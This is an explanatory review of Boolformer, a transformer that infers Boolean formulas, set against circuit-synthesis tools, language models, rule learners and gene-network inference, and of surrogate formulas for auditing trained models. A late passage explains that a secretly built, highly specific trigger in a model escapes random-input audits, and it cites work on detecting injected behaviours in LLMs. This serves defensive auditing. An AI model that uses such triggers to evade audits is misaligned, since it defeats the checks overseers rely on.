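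The second stage follows AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. A second part of the network learns to estimate how promising an unfinished circuit is, and a tree search uses this estimate and the first part's probabilities. The reward is 1 if the circuit matches the target; otherwise there is a penalty that grows with the number of rows on which the last gate is wrong. Neither stage would work well alone. A search that started from random choices would almost never reach a target, and the network can't learn to recognise an unpromising circuit from the ones cut from real designs, because all of those are successes.

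Li, Zhang and colleagues had reported trouble training on pieces of real designs. They suspected that such pieces are already close to their smallest size, so a network can learn little from them about shrinking circuits. ShortCircuit starts from a truth table and has no original circuit to shrink, which may be why training on real pieces worked for it.

### A test on real functions

Tsaras and colleagues tested ShortCircuit on 500 truth tables with eight inputs. It solved 98% of them, compared with 85% for Boolformer. On the tables that both solved, ShortCircuit's circuits were 13.14% smaller. (The paper's conclusion gives 15.13%, which is the same gap as a percentage of the smaller size.) Some of this difference probably comes from the format, since a circuit can reuse an intermediate result that a formula has to write out again. Boolformer was faster, taking 0.75 seconds per table compared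 with ShortCircuit's 1.2.

The test tables came from the same 20 designs as ShortCircuit's training data. Adders and multipliers repeat the same small structures, so some of the test functions were probably very similar to ones in training. Boolformer had learned only from random formulas. The Boolformer version tested also predates the 2025 retraining, and it used beam search with ten candidates.

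Given those handicaps, 85% is a respectable result for Boolformer. It partly shows how well the model handles functions from an unfamiliar source, since it can handle most small functions from real hardware. But these functions are simple, with circuits of about ten gates, and Boolformer failed mainly on the larger ones.

Search accounts for a little under half of ShortCircuit's 13-point lead. When it took the most probable gate every time, with no real search, it solved 92.2% of the tables in 0.11 seconds each. Eight simulations per gate raised this to 98%. With 256 simulations it reached 98.6%, solving three more of the 500 tables than with eight, but took 106 seconds per table.

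ShortCircuit reports circuits 18.62% smaller than ABC's, but the difference depends heavily on how ABC is run. The sizes below are for the truth tables that ShortCircuit solved, and those marked "about" are calculated from the percentages that Tsaras and colleagues report.

| Source of the circuit | Average AND gates |
|---|---|
| ABC, without optimisation | about 11.6 |
| Piece of the original design | about 10.0 |
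| ABC, then resyn2 | about 9.46 |
| ShortCircuit | 9.44 |
| Piece of the original design, then resyn2 | 9.37 |

In the first row, ABC only translates the table into a circuit, without trying to shrink it. Anyone who cared about size would also run resyn2, which reduces ShortCircuit's advantage to 0.26%, or about one gate per 40 circuits. The first row is therefore a weak baseline, like the unminimised DNF in the Boolformer paper's comparator example. Tsaras and colleagues call the circuits in the last row optimal, but they acknowledge that resyn2 can't guarantee that, so those circuits are only a strong reference point.

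### Tables with no structure to find

A newer benchmark asks for something much harder. Stoll, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *GraphBench*, include a circuit-generation task with 1.2 million random truth tables, each with six to eight inputs and one or two outputs. They made a reference circuit for each table by running a long sequence of ABC's optimisation steps. A submitted circuit scores

100 × (gates in the reference circuit) / (gates in the submitted circuit)

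if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong on even one row. The final score is the average over all tables, so 100 means doing about as well as the reference, and a better method could score more.

ABC's simplest conversion scores 75.76, and its heaviest standard script reaches 95.28. The benchmark includes no score for any trained network. Stoll and colleagues tried LayerDAG and Directo, two general-purpose networks that generate graphs, and neither ever produced a circuit that matched its truth table.

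A mask like Circuit Transformer's would at least rule out finished circuits that are wrong, but it wouldn't solve the problem of length. GraphBench's reference circuits average 126 nodes, while Circuit Transformer handles about 30 gates and Tsaras and colleagues limited ShortCircuit to 30. Boolformer fails on typical random functions of five variables, so a network trained on simple functions is of little use here. GraphBench is a good test for methods that compress arbitrary tables, but it doesn't show much about how a network would do on functions that people designed, which are the ones a reader might hope to understand.

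### Could a general language model do the job?

A general-purpose language model can also write Boolean formulas, and it can check them if it has access to a computer. Researchers have tested such models on several related tasks, and the results varied widely.

*SymbolBench* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 65 Boolean networks from biology. Each network has fewer than 20 variables, most of which represent things like genes that are on or off, and each variable has a logical rule that determines its next state. The models saw 30 pairs of states, before and after one step, and had to write the rules. A network with 19 variables has more than 500,000 possible states, so 30 pairs cover only a tiny fraction of them.

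LogicGep, a genetic programming tool made for this task, predicted the next states with 95.2% accuracy, and with 89.5% accuracy from new starting conditions. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters, reached 67.1% and 65.5%, even with descriptions of what the variables meant. But the language models often beat the specialised tools on the benchmark's numerical equations. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference partly to Boolean rules having no adjustable constants.

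Combining the two approaches had mixed effects. When GPT-4o-mini only judged LogicGep's candidate rules, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed 1s and false 1s, rose from 88.0 to 90.9. With new starting conditions, it rose only from 80.0 to 80.4. When GPT-4o-mini supplied LogicGep's starting rules, the score fell to 77.5. All the language models in the main comparison were small or old, so the gap is weak evidence of what current models can do.

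Stronger models have done much better at synthesis, the task of constructing a program or circuit that meets a formal specification. In *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?*, Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis (2026) gave GPT-5 one attempt at each problem. One set had 148 problems, each asking for an expression that satisfied logical conditions and, in some cases, followed a prescribed grammar. GPT-5 solved 143 of them, and the best conventional tool, cvc5, solved 137.

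In reactive synthesis, the answer is a circuit with memory that must respond correctly to an endless stream of inputs. The conventional tool solved 396 of 433 such problems, and GPT-5 solved 229. When GPT-5 had to write out individual AND gates instead of using a more readable language, it solved only 150, and 145 of its answers weren't valid files.

Two months later, *Natural Synthesis* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about reactive synthesis. It covered all 1,586 problems from the 2025 competition, including those for which the right answer is a proof that no circuit can meet the specification. The winning conventional tool had solved 1,297. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt. A verification program then returned an example of how each failed design went wrong, and two rounds of corrections raised the total to 1,467.

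The feedback thus added only 75 problems, and GPT-5.5 was ahead without it. Much of the change seems to come from a newer model with far more room to reason. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved just 123. It also wrote in Verilog, a hardware language that is much more compact than a list of gates. (The results table in *Natural Synthesis* shows GPT-5's earlier score as 229 out of 1,586, which makes it look worse than it was, because Egolf and colleagues had posed only 433 of those problems.)

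In these tasks the model starts from a compact description of what the circuit should do. There is some evidence that language models handle truth tables less well. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models the truth table of an invented two-input operator and asked them to apply it. GPT-4o was right every time when it applied the operator once, but only 72.5% of the time when it applied it twice in a row. Giving GPT-4o the same operator as code raised the second figure to 93.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 92.5% with tables to 100% with code.

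*When Specifications Conflict* (2026) gave newer models two contradictory descriptions of one Boolean function. Most followed a formula or a list of gates rather than a truth table. This preference doesn't prove that they can't read tables, but it fits the idea that they work more easily with a rule than with a list of cases.

None of these studies includes Boolformer's own task, finding a short formula for a complete table. But a model that can run programs could pass the table to ABC or a SAT solver and check the resulting formula on every row, which probably makes Boolformer unnecessary for a single table.

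Cost and speed matter when there are thousands of tables. GPT-5's attempts at the 148 expression problems cost about 1.8 cents each, and the successful ones took 29 seconds on average. At that rate, 10,000 formulas would cost about $180 and take 80 hours if produced one after another. Boolformer takes 0.06 seconds per formula, so it would need ten minutes. But ABC can shrink a small circuit in about a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor, and it never changes the function. Speed is therefore no reason to choose Boolformer over the conventional tools when the table is complete.

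## How good are its rules on incomplete and noisy real data?

D'Ascoli and colleagues argue that Boolformer is most useful when rows are missing and some bits are wrong, as in medical records or gene activity measurements. For such data they use the noisy version of the model, which accepts up to 120 columns but was trained on formulas with at most six active variables.

### What makes a formula hard to recover

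D'Ascoli and colleagues first tested the noisy model on 10,000 examples from its own generator. They varied the number of rows, the share of flipped bits, and the numbers of active and inactive variables, and counted a formula as correct only if it made no mistakes on new rows. The model succeeded more often with more rows, and less often with more flipped bits or more inactive variables. Its success rate also fell as the number of active variables grew, much faster than it does for complete tables. In 2023, they credited the model with an "excellent ability" to pick out the relevant variables and discard noise, but by 2025 they wrote only that it copes relatively well.

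Active variables hurt performance so much partly because each one is another bit that can be wrong. Each one also doubles the number of input combinations the formula has to get right, and a short sample may contain only a few of them.

Inactive variables do less harm, because ruling them out takes surprisingly little information. There are about 3.7 billion ways to choose six columns out of 120, so identifying the right six takes about 32 bits. With 60 columns it takes about 26. If 10% of the outputs are wrong, each row can supply at most

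1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

Going from 60 columns to 120 therefore raises the theoretical minimum only from about 48 rows to about 60.

By the same calculation, some failures are unavoidable, because no method could reliably identify six active variables from 30 rows at that noise level, let alone the formula that joins them. D'Ascoli and colleagues ran no other program on these examples, so it is hard to tell how close Boolformer comes to the best possible result.

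### Rules for real tables

The Boolformer paper tested the model on real data from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark (PMLB), a public collection of datasets on subjects such as credit scores, heart disease and chess. Boolformer reads only bits, so the paper dropped every continuous column and split each categorical column into binary ones. It kept the datasets that had fewer than 120 columns after this conversion, and held out a random 25% of the rows for testing.

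They scored each method by F1, which is

2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of 1s that the method correctly predicts, FP the number of 0s that it mistakes for 1s, and FN the number of 1s that it misses.

The comparison included logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each column, and random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees. On average, Boolformer scored about the same as logistic regression, slightly below a forest of 100 trees, and slightly above a forest with a single tree. D'Ascoli and colleagues give individual scores for several datasets, including these three:

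| Dataset | Boolformer | Logistic regression | Forest of 100 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.987 |
| Horse colic | 0.900 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| Labor | 0.960 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The gap on chess is larger than it looks, because Boolformer made about four times as many mistakes per correctly predicted 1 as the forest did. On labor, the gap may be a single row. That dataset has only 57 rows, so the test set has about 14, and 12 correctly predicted 1s with one mistake would give the F1 of 0.960.

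Logistic regression tended to win on medical datasets such as heart_h, where no exact logical rule exists and many factors each shift the odds a little. Boolformer tended to win where the answer follows a rule that no set of weights can express. One such rule is (w AND x) OR (y AND z), which gives 1 on rows 1100 and 0011, and 0 on rows 1010 and 0101. Logistic regression adds a constant to the weights of the columns that are 1, and outputs 1 when a row's total is above zero. In each pair of rows, every column is 1 exactly once, so both pairs have the same combined total. No weights can reproduce the rule, because that combined total would have to be positive for the first pair and zero or negative for the second.

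The average results are respectable for a network that never trained on real data, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, mainly because of the baselines. D'Ascoli and colleagues ran the forests with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, and treated the forest with one tree as an ordinary decision tree. With those settings, each tree learns from a random resample that leaves out about 37% of the rows, and considers only a few randomly chosen columns at each split. This makes sense for 100 trees, because their different mistakes tend to cancel out when they vote, but it weakens a single tree. An ordinary decision tree, with its size tuned on held-out data, would be a stronger baseline.

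The defaults also distort the comparison of sizes, because scikit-learn keeps splitting a tree until it can't separate the training rows any further. Boolformer's formulas usually have a few dozen nodes, while the trees have up to several hundred, a difference d'Ascoli and colleagues call remarkable. Limiting the depth would make the trees much smaller, and on noisy data it might also make them more accurate.

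Dropping the continuous columns hurts the other methods more than it hurts Boolformer, because they can use a patient's age or blood pressure directly. Boolformer's win on horse colic therefore shows only that it did better with the remaining columns. A random forest given all the columns might have beaten it.

For readability, d'Ascoli and colleagues show only the datasets on which the forest of 100 trees had an F1 above 0.75. If anything, this favours the forest, because it removes the datasets on which the forest did badly. The cutoff doesn't guarantee that a dataset contains a pattern worth finding, because a rule that always outputs 1 has an F1 of 0.75 if 60% of the rows are 1s.

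Most importantly, the test omits programs designed to learn short rules. Such programs have existed for decades, and a user who wants a readable formula would otherwise choose one of them. Without them, the test can show that Boolformer's formulas predict about as well as some standard methods, but not that a transformer is a good way to find such formulas.

### The mushroom formula

The best-known of these formulas predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous, with an F1 of 0.96. In the 2023 version, d'Ascoli and colleagues print it as

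gill size OR ring type 3 OR (stalk root 1 AND cap surface 3) OR (stalk surface below ring 2 AND (stalk root 1 OR gill size)).

The numbers in the rule are codes for categories, so nobody can apply it without the list of codes. For example, gill size is either broad or narrow, and the formula doesn't show which is coded as 1.

With seven leaves and six gates, the formula is also longer than necessary. Whenever gill size is 1, the output is already 1, so the second mention of gill size makes no difference. Deleting it leaves six leaves. Stalk root 1 then appears in two ANDs, and factoring it out leaves five:

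gill size OR ring type 3 OR (stalk root 1 AND (cap surface 3 OR stalk surface below ring 2)).

This version has four gates and matches the original formula on every input. No formula for this function can be shorter, because the function depends on five variables and each must appear at least once. A user could get the same improvement by passing Boolformer's output through a simplifier that can factor.

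A better rule was available long before Boolformer. *Mushroom Database* (1987), the documentation that accompanies the dataset, includes rules that Włodzisław Duch contributed in 1997, after his team had extracted logical rules from neural networks. The simplest looks only at odour. It classes a mushroom as poisonous unless it smells of almond, smells of anise or has no smell:

NOT (almond OR anise OR none).

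This takes two gates. It misses 120 of the 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and raises no false alarms, so it is right for 8,004 of the 8,124 mushrooms, or 98.52%. Its F1 is

2 × 3,796 / (2 × 3,796 + 120) ≈ 0.984.

An F1 of 0.96 on the same mushrooms would mean roughly 300 mistakes, compared with 120 for Duch's rule. The comparison is slightly uneven because Duch's figure covers the whole dataset and Boolformer's score should come from held-out rows, but a rule with two gates can't overfit much.

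Duch's longer rules do better still. Adding "OR spore print is green" brings the rule to three gates and cuts the misses to 48. Adding two more conditions, one on the stalk and one on the cap and habitat, brings it to eight gates and classifies every mushroom correctly. Boolformer's printed formula has six gates, only two fewer than this perfect rule, but makes far more mistakes than the three-gate one.

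It isn't clear why Boolformer missed the odour rule, which needs only three binary columns. Its training data may have included almost no groups of columns like the nine for odour, where exactly one column is 1 in each row. Boolformer may also have received too few of the rows, since it trained on samples of at most 300 rows and three quarters of this dataset is more than 6,000.

Even a perfect score here would tell us little about real mushrooms. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), the rows are hypothetical samples of 23 species from a field guide, which states that no simple rule can determine whether a mushroom is edible. Each species has about 350 rows on average, so a random split almost certainly puts every common species in both the training and the test rows. A rule can then score well by identifying species from the training rows, and may still fail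 on a new species.

### Learners that search each table afresh

Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024), in *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions*, look for the most accurate formula at each length, where length counts every variable, AND, OR and NOT. They set aside 30% of the training rows and start with formulas of length 1. A solver finds the formula that best fits the other 70%, and they test it on the 30%. They then allow one more symbol and repeat. When two lengths in a row do worse than the best so far, they stop, choose a length from before the decline, and search again using all the training rows.

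The solver learns from failed attempts which combinations of choices cannot work, so it can rule out whole groups of formulas without trying each one. If it finishes in time, the result is still the best formula of that length on the training rows.

Their method also handles continuous columns, which Boolformer's test discarded. During the search, the solver chooses the cutoff that turns each number into a bit. One of its rules for breast cancer is

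NOT (bare nuclei ≥ 6 OR clump thickness ≥ 7 OR uniformity of cell size ≥ 5),

where each number is a score for a tissue sample. This rule has two gates and was right on 97.1% of the held-out cases. On a dataset about students who drop out, the solver put the cutoff for courses passed in the second semester at two, whereas a simpler version of the method always used the median, which was five. The simpler version was significantly less accurate there.

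Across seven datasets, the formulas with a single cutoff per column averaged 2.8 to 6.9 symbols in length. They were about as accurate as random forests and XGBoost, another method that combines many trees. The gap was less than one percentage point on the best dataset and four points on the worst. Unlike d'Ascoli and colleagues, Jaakkola and colleagues tuned both methods, with 100 trials of different settings.

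Boolformer's formulas of a few dozen nodes nearly match an untuned forest, which isn't much of an achievement if half a dozen symbols can nearly match a tuned one on many real tables. However, the two studies mostly used different data and different scores, so comparing them can't show which method finds better rules.

Boolformer is far faster than the search with a single cutoff. It takes seconds, while the search averaged two minutes per training run on the easiest dataset and more than five days on the hardest, using eight processor cores. The forests and XGBoost took less than five minutes on a laptop. Someone with hundreds of tables might reasonably use Boolformer for a first look, because the search would take too long.

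BoolXAI, which Rosenberg and colleagues described in *Explainable AI using Expressive Boolean Formulas* (2023), is a compromise between a full search and a single guess. It starts with a formula and repeatedly makes small changes, within a size limit that the user sets. Its operators include AtLeast, which outputs 1 when at least a given number of its inputs are 1. "At least two of x, y and z" is a single operator in BoolXAI, but takes four gates with AND and OR:

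(x AND y) OR (z AND (x OR y)).

Medical checklists often have this form, and so does the majority function. Boolformer fails on the majority function with six inputs, even when it has the complete table. Rosenberg and colleagues found BoolXAI generally competitive with other classifiers. D'Ascoli and colleagues cite this work as a model for adding operators with more inputs to Boolformer, but didn't include it in their comparison.

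In *TT-SPARSE*, Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin (2026) train a new neural network on each dataset, but build it from nodes small enough to convert exactly into formulas. Each node selects k columns, adds the weights of those that equal 1 to a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero. After training, a program runs all 2^k input combinations through each node and minimises the resulting truth table with the Quine-McCluskey algorithm. For example, a node with weights 2, 1 and 1 for x, y and z and a constant of −1.5 computes x OR (y AND z).

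The hard part is learning which columns to select. Ordinary training changes numbers gradually, but a column is either in or out. During training, the network therefore calculates how to adjust its selections as if each column were partly in, to the degree

πᵢ = σ(sᵢ/τ + c).

Here sᵢ is the column's score and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The temperature τ controls how sharp the choice is, and a program sets c so that the degrees add up to k. The network still makes its predictions with exactly k columns per node, so the formulas describe what it computes.

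Under Soegeng and colleagues' equations, a single node of this kind cannot represent XOR, although they write that such nodes can represent any Boolean function of their inputs. XOR must output 1 on rows 01 and 10 and 0 on rows 00 and 11. Both pairs of rows have the same combined total, so a single node fails for the same reason that logistic regression failed above. Several nodes together can represent XOR because a final layer adds up their outputs.

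Because of that final layer, the user gets a set of short formulas with weights, plus weights for some of the original columns, instead of a single rule. This suits problems like heart disease, where many factors each contribute a little. On a heart dataset, a small TT-Sparse model reached a ROC-AUC of 91%, meaning it would rank a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it 91% of the time.

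Soegeng and colleagues report that TT-Sparse combined accuracy and simplicity better than existing rule learners across 28 datasets. All three disclose an affiliation with a company that sells applications of TT-Sparse, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Which genes control which?

D'Ascoli and colleagues' other application is in biology. Some genes make products that switch other genes on or off, and biologists draw these influences as a network of arrows. Klemmer, Hemedan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From prior knowledge to data-informed models* that a static network can't capture how such a system changes over time. A Boolean network captures these changes with a rule for each gene's next state.

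*An Evaluation of Methods for Inferring Boolean Networks from Time-Series Data* (Berestovsky and Nakhleh, 2013) divides the task into two steps: turning measurements of gene activity into bits, and finding the rules that connect the bits at one moment to those at the next. Boolformer does only the second step.

Suppose that four genes follow these rules:

next A = NOT C

next B = A

next C = A AND B

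next D = A

If only A is on at the start, the network goes through five states and then repeats:

| Time | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boolformer infers the rule for each gene separately. For gene C, it receives five rows, one for each time from 0 to 4. The inputs are the states of the other genes at that time, and the output is the state of C one step later. Every gene in the resulting formula counts as an influence on C and gets an arrow to it.

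The formula A AND D predicts C perfectly in this recording, because B and D are always equal. But it gets the wiring wrong, since B affects C and D does not. If a biologist disabled D, the formula would predict that C never switches on, but in the real network C would behave as before.

Scoring the wiring therefore tests more than scoring the predictions does. The faulty network in the example includes four of the five real arrows and adds one false arrow, so its structural F1 is 0.8 even though all its predictions are correct. *Learning restricted Boolean network model by time-series data* describes this as a general difficulty and adds that a typical dataset has many more genes than observations.

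A formula can also achieve high predictive accuracy by predicting no change. Genes often keep their state from one step to the next, so the formula "next C = C" does well without explaining anything. Even in the example above, where genes change state often, predicting no change is right 12 times out of 20. D'Ascoli and colleagues prevent this by hiding each gene's own state from the network when it generates the rule for that gene.

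D'Ascoli and colleagues tested Boolformer on a benchmark from Pušnik and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Review and assessment of Boolean approaches for inference of gene regulatory networks*. The benchmark contains 30 networks with 16 to 64 genes each, and it scores both predictions and wiring. Accuracy would be a poor measure of wiring because most possible arrows don't exist. A network of 64 genes has 4,032 possible arrows between different genes. If each gene has three regulators, only 192 of those arrows are real, and a method that reports no arrows is still 95% accurate. So besides F1, they report Youden's J, which would be 0 for that method. J is the share of real arrows that a method finds minus the share of nonexistent arrows that it reports.

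Boolformer did about as well as GABNI and MIBNI, the best of the five existing methods in the benchmark, and ran in seconds while the other methods took up to an hour. Collecting the data takes much longer than an hour, so the speed matters most to a researcher who wants to repeat the inference many times, for instance to see which arrows remain when some measurements are left out.

Boolformer also supplies more detail than GABNI and MIBNI, which, according to d'Ascoli and colleagues, identify only the most important regulators of each gene and whether each one activates or inhibits it. MIBNI, described in Barman and Kwon's *A novel mutual information-based Boolean network inference method* (2017), first selects the genes whose states carry the most information about the target, then repeatedly swaps a selected gene for an unselected one if this improves the predictions. It allows only a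 restricted set of rules for combining the selected genes. Boolformer can write any AND/OR/NOT formula within its length limit, although it has difficulty with more than six or seven regulators.

Researchers inferred the benchmark's 30 reference networks from biological data, so a high score means agreement with accepted models, which may contain mistakes.

### What the gene data leave out

Hiding a gene's own state has a cost: Boolformer can never discover that a gene regulates itself. Some genes, once a signal has turned them on, keep themselves on after the signal has gone. The rule for such a gene is

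next X = X OR signal.

Without X among the inputs, the rows with no signal sometimes have the output 1 and sometimes 0, so no formula that uses only the signal can fit them all. Boolformer might then include another gene that X switches on, because that gene's state resembles X's. This would add a false arrow to the network, which would also be missing a real one. A less drastic fix would be to keep X's own state in the table and discard only the formula "next X = X" from the ten candidates.

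Relying on one recording is risky for any method. *Data-driven inference of Boolean networks from transcriptomes to predict cellular differentiation* warns that purely data-based inference can overfit, and that it can become circular when the same dataset is used both to infer the network and to confirm it. Turning measurements into bits adds to the risk, because a gene whose activity hovers around the cutoff seems to switch on and off, and a formula may fit those apparent switches.

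*SAILoR* (Pušnik, Mraz and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems by using more information. It starts from reference networks, which can contain known interactions or just show what gene networks typically look like. It uses the original continuous measurements as well as the bits to identify likely regulators, and an evolutionary search then balances the evidence from the data against the reference networks. Boolformer's only prior knowledge comes from its random formula generator, which isn't based on biology, and its input can't include known interactions.

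LogicGep, the genetic programming tool that beat the language models on Boolean networks, first evolves several promising formulas for each gene, since many can fit the binarized data equally well. It then trains a small neural network on the original continuous measurements to choose among them. A researcher could choose among Boolformer's ten candidates in a similar way, without retraining Boolformer.

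## How could it be used to explain a trained model from the outside?

In Boolformer's published tests on real tables, the formulas explain the data, not a trained model. The mushroom formula, for example, predicts which mushrooms the dataset labels as poisonous. A neural network trained on the same table might rely on odour and ignore gill size, and the formula would not show this. To explain the network, a user has to replace the labels with the network's outputs and fit a new formula. That formula is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complex one to describe it. Its fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output.

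Nobody seems to have published a test of Boolformer on a trained model's outputs. D'Ascoli and colleagues present it as a readable alternative to other classifiers rather than as a way to explain them.

The two uses are easy to confuse because an accurate model mostly agrees with its data. If a network is right on 95% of rows, a formula that matches every label has 95% fidelity to the network but reproduces none of its mistakes. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted weighted rules to the decisions of language models they had trained to sort texts into two classes, such as spam and not spam. Average fidelity across six tasks was 88.8%, and it was 88.7% when they refitted the weights to the correct labels instead.

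Inputs that the model gets wrong are more informative, because a rule can't match both the model and the label on them. On 281 such texts, the rules fitted to the models' decisions reproduced 66.2% of the mistakes, the refitted rules reproduced 63.7%, and rules based only on which words a text contains reproduced 50.9%. The refitted rules probably did so well because their features still came from the models' internal states.

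In *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) deliberately mix the two uses. They convert a language model into a logic circuit that replaces it, and fit the circuit only to training examples that the model gets right, so that it doesn't waste capacity on copying mistakes. This makes sense for a replacement, but an auditor looking for the model's mistakes needs the examples that were left out.

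A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still describe the data poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but predicted the real outcomes worse than a simple linear model trained directly on the data.

Querying a model can also show things that its training data can't. Suppose everyone with a mortgage in a bank's records also has a steady job. The records can't show which of the two a model relies on, but an auditor can invent an applicant with a mortgage and no job and see what the model does.

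### Query, fit, compare

*Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (2023) describes how to fit formulas to a classifier's answers, using a solver that looks for the most accurate formula of each length. With Boolformer in place of the solver, the procedure would be:

1. Choose yes/no features that describe an input.
2. Query the model on every combination of features and record its answers in a table.
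3. Have Boolformer write a formula for the table.
4. Measure the formula's fidelity.
5. Inspect the rows on which the formula and the model disagree.

Here is an invented example. A bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans. An auditor describes applicants by eight features: steady income, savings, guarantor, homeowner, over 65, recently widowed, recently moved, and applied on paper. After 256 queries, the auditor obtains this formula for approval:

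steady income AND (savings OR guarantor).

The formula has two gates and agrees with the network on 250 of the 256 rows, a fidelity of 97.7%. On the other six, the network refuses applicants whom the formula would approve. All six are over 65, were recently widowed, moved recently and applied on paper. The network refuses all sixteen applicants with this combination, but the formula also refuses the other ten, for lack of income or security.

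From the fidelity alone, the auditor might conclude that the network follows a sensible rule with a few random exceptions. In fact it refuses a group of bereaved pensioners however much they have saved. Adding

AND NOT (over 65 AND recently widowed AND recently moved AND applied on paper)

brings the formula to six gates and 100% fidelity.

The noisy version of Boolformer would be a poor choice for this audit, because its training encourages it to ignore a few odd rows. If the network always gives the same answer to the same input, the table contains no errors, so every odd row is real behaviour. The noiseless version or an ordinary logic minimiser would suit the task better.

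Fidelity also depends on the weight given to each row. Each combination appears once in the table, but some are much rarer among real applicants. If one applicant in 5,000 falls into the six rows, fidelity measured on real applicants is 99.98%, and the problem is even easier to miss.

### What happens with 40 features?

Forty features have about 1.1 × 10^12 (2^40) combinations. Trying them all at 1,000 queries per second would take 35 years, so the auditor has to fit the formula to a sample.

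Suppose that the auditor then compares the formula with the network on 300 new random inputs and finds no disagreement. If the two disagree on a share p of all inputs, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, that is

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%.

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below about 1%. But 1% of all inputs is still about 10^10 inputs. Three million checks without a disagreement would lower the limit to one in a million, which would still allow disagreement on about a million inputs.

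The auditor must not use the 300 inputs to fit or choose the formula. Using them to pick the best of Boolformer's ten candidates would raise the limit to about 1.75%.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the auditor sampled from. Suppose the bank's network has 32 more features but still follows the same rule. If the auditor sets each feature by a coin flip, the formula and the network disagree on 2.3% of inputs, and 300 checks will almost certainly find a disagreement. If the auditor instead checks 300 real applicants, and the formula and the network disagree on one in 5,000 such applicants, there is a 94% chance that the checks will find no disagreement.

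Inputs chosen by coin flips, though, would almost certainly miss a rule that applies only when 20 particular features have particular values, because only about one random input in a million meets that condition. Someone who secretly builds a trigger into a model can make it at least this specific and still activate it at will, so a low disagreement rate on random inputs doesn't protect against such triggers.

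An auditor can also choose queries more cleverly. As Li, Fan and colleagues note, TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published in 1995, extracts a surrogate decision tree by querying a trained network. When too few examples reach a branch, TREPAN generates new inputs that meet the conditions along that branch and has the network label them. It first extends the branches that many inputs reach and that match the network poorly.

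Boolformer can't gather more data itself, but a user could query the trained model on inputs where two of the ten candidate formulas give different outputs. At least one of the two must be wrong about the model, and the model's output would show which. The user could then add the new rows to the table and run Boolformer again.

### Who chooses the features?

A loan application is already a list of facts, but for a text or an image, someone first has to choose yes/no questions to ask about each input, such as "does this message mention money?" Single pixels are poor inputs because even a 16 × 16 black-and-white image has 256 bits, more than twice the 120 columns that Boolformer accepts, and a formula about single pixels would explain little.

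If two messages have the same answers to every question but get different outputs from the model, no formula based on those questions can be right about both. Such a conflict is a warning that the list of questions leaves out something the model relies on, but the auditor will see it only if the sample contains several messages with the same answers.

Adding questions makes conflicts rarer but requires more data. *Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* bounds overfitting, the gap between the best possible error on a sample and in general. With three features, 1,000 examples are enough to keep the expected gap below 4.5 percentage points. Under this bound, each extra feature doubles the number of examples, so eight features would need about 32,000.

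Querying a language model on a chosen combination of features is also hard, because someone has to write a text with exactly those features, and any text will inevitably have others. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, avoids this by collecting thousands of topics and using the nearest existing one whenever the analysis requires a new combination.

A second neural network can answer the questions automatically, but its answers may encode the final decision. Gao and colleagues trained a small network to predict the 16 features in each of their rules from the text, while keeping the rules fixed. The rules then matched the original classifiers on 91.1% of texts. When they also trained the network to match the classifiers' decisions, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the network predicted the features less accurately. The gain therefore didn't come from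 a better account of the features. The same network reached 92.8% without any rule.

### Rules for language models

Gao and colleagues also fitted Boolean rules with at most five literals. These are the fidelities on new texts:

| Task | Boolean rule | Rule using 16 words | Always the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 98.0% | 92.3% | 50.0% |
| Formality | 94.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |
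| Toxicity | 89.5% | 61.0% | 57.2% |
| Film reviews | 83.3% | 69.8% | 52.2% |
| Sentiment | 81.8% | 62.3% | 56.2% |
| Sarcasm | 69.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |

The Boolean rules use features from inside the classifiers, so only the word rules explain the classifiers purely from the outside. The word rules average 71.7%. They work well for spam detection, where words like "cash" indicate spam, but on toxicity they barely beat giving the same answer every time.

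Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, use broader concepts as features. They study two language models that judge whether a prompt is harmful. For each decision, another language model proposes concepts for and against it, and a check removes any concept not supported by the influential words in the prompt. One judge wrongly flagged a question about cutting the heads off fish. The explanation was that the prompt was harmful because of "cutting off heads", despite the "culinary context". A program merges many such explanations into general rules.

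Across seven datasets, these rules agreed with the judges on 57% to 98% of prompts. The highest figures come from collections such as HarmBench, which consists of harmful requests, so a rule that always answers "harmful" would also score well. On XSTest, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, the rules agreed with one judge on 74% of prompts and with the other on 60%.

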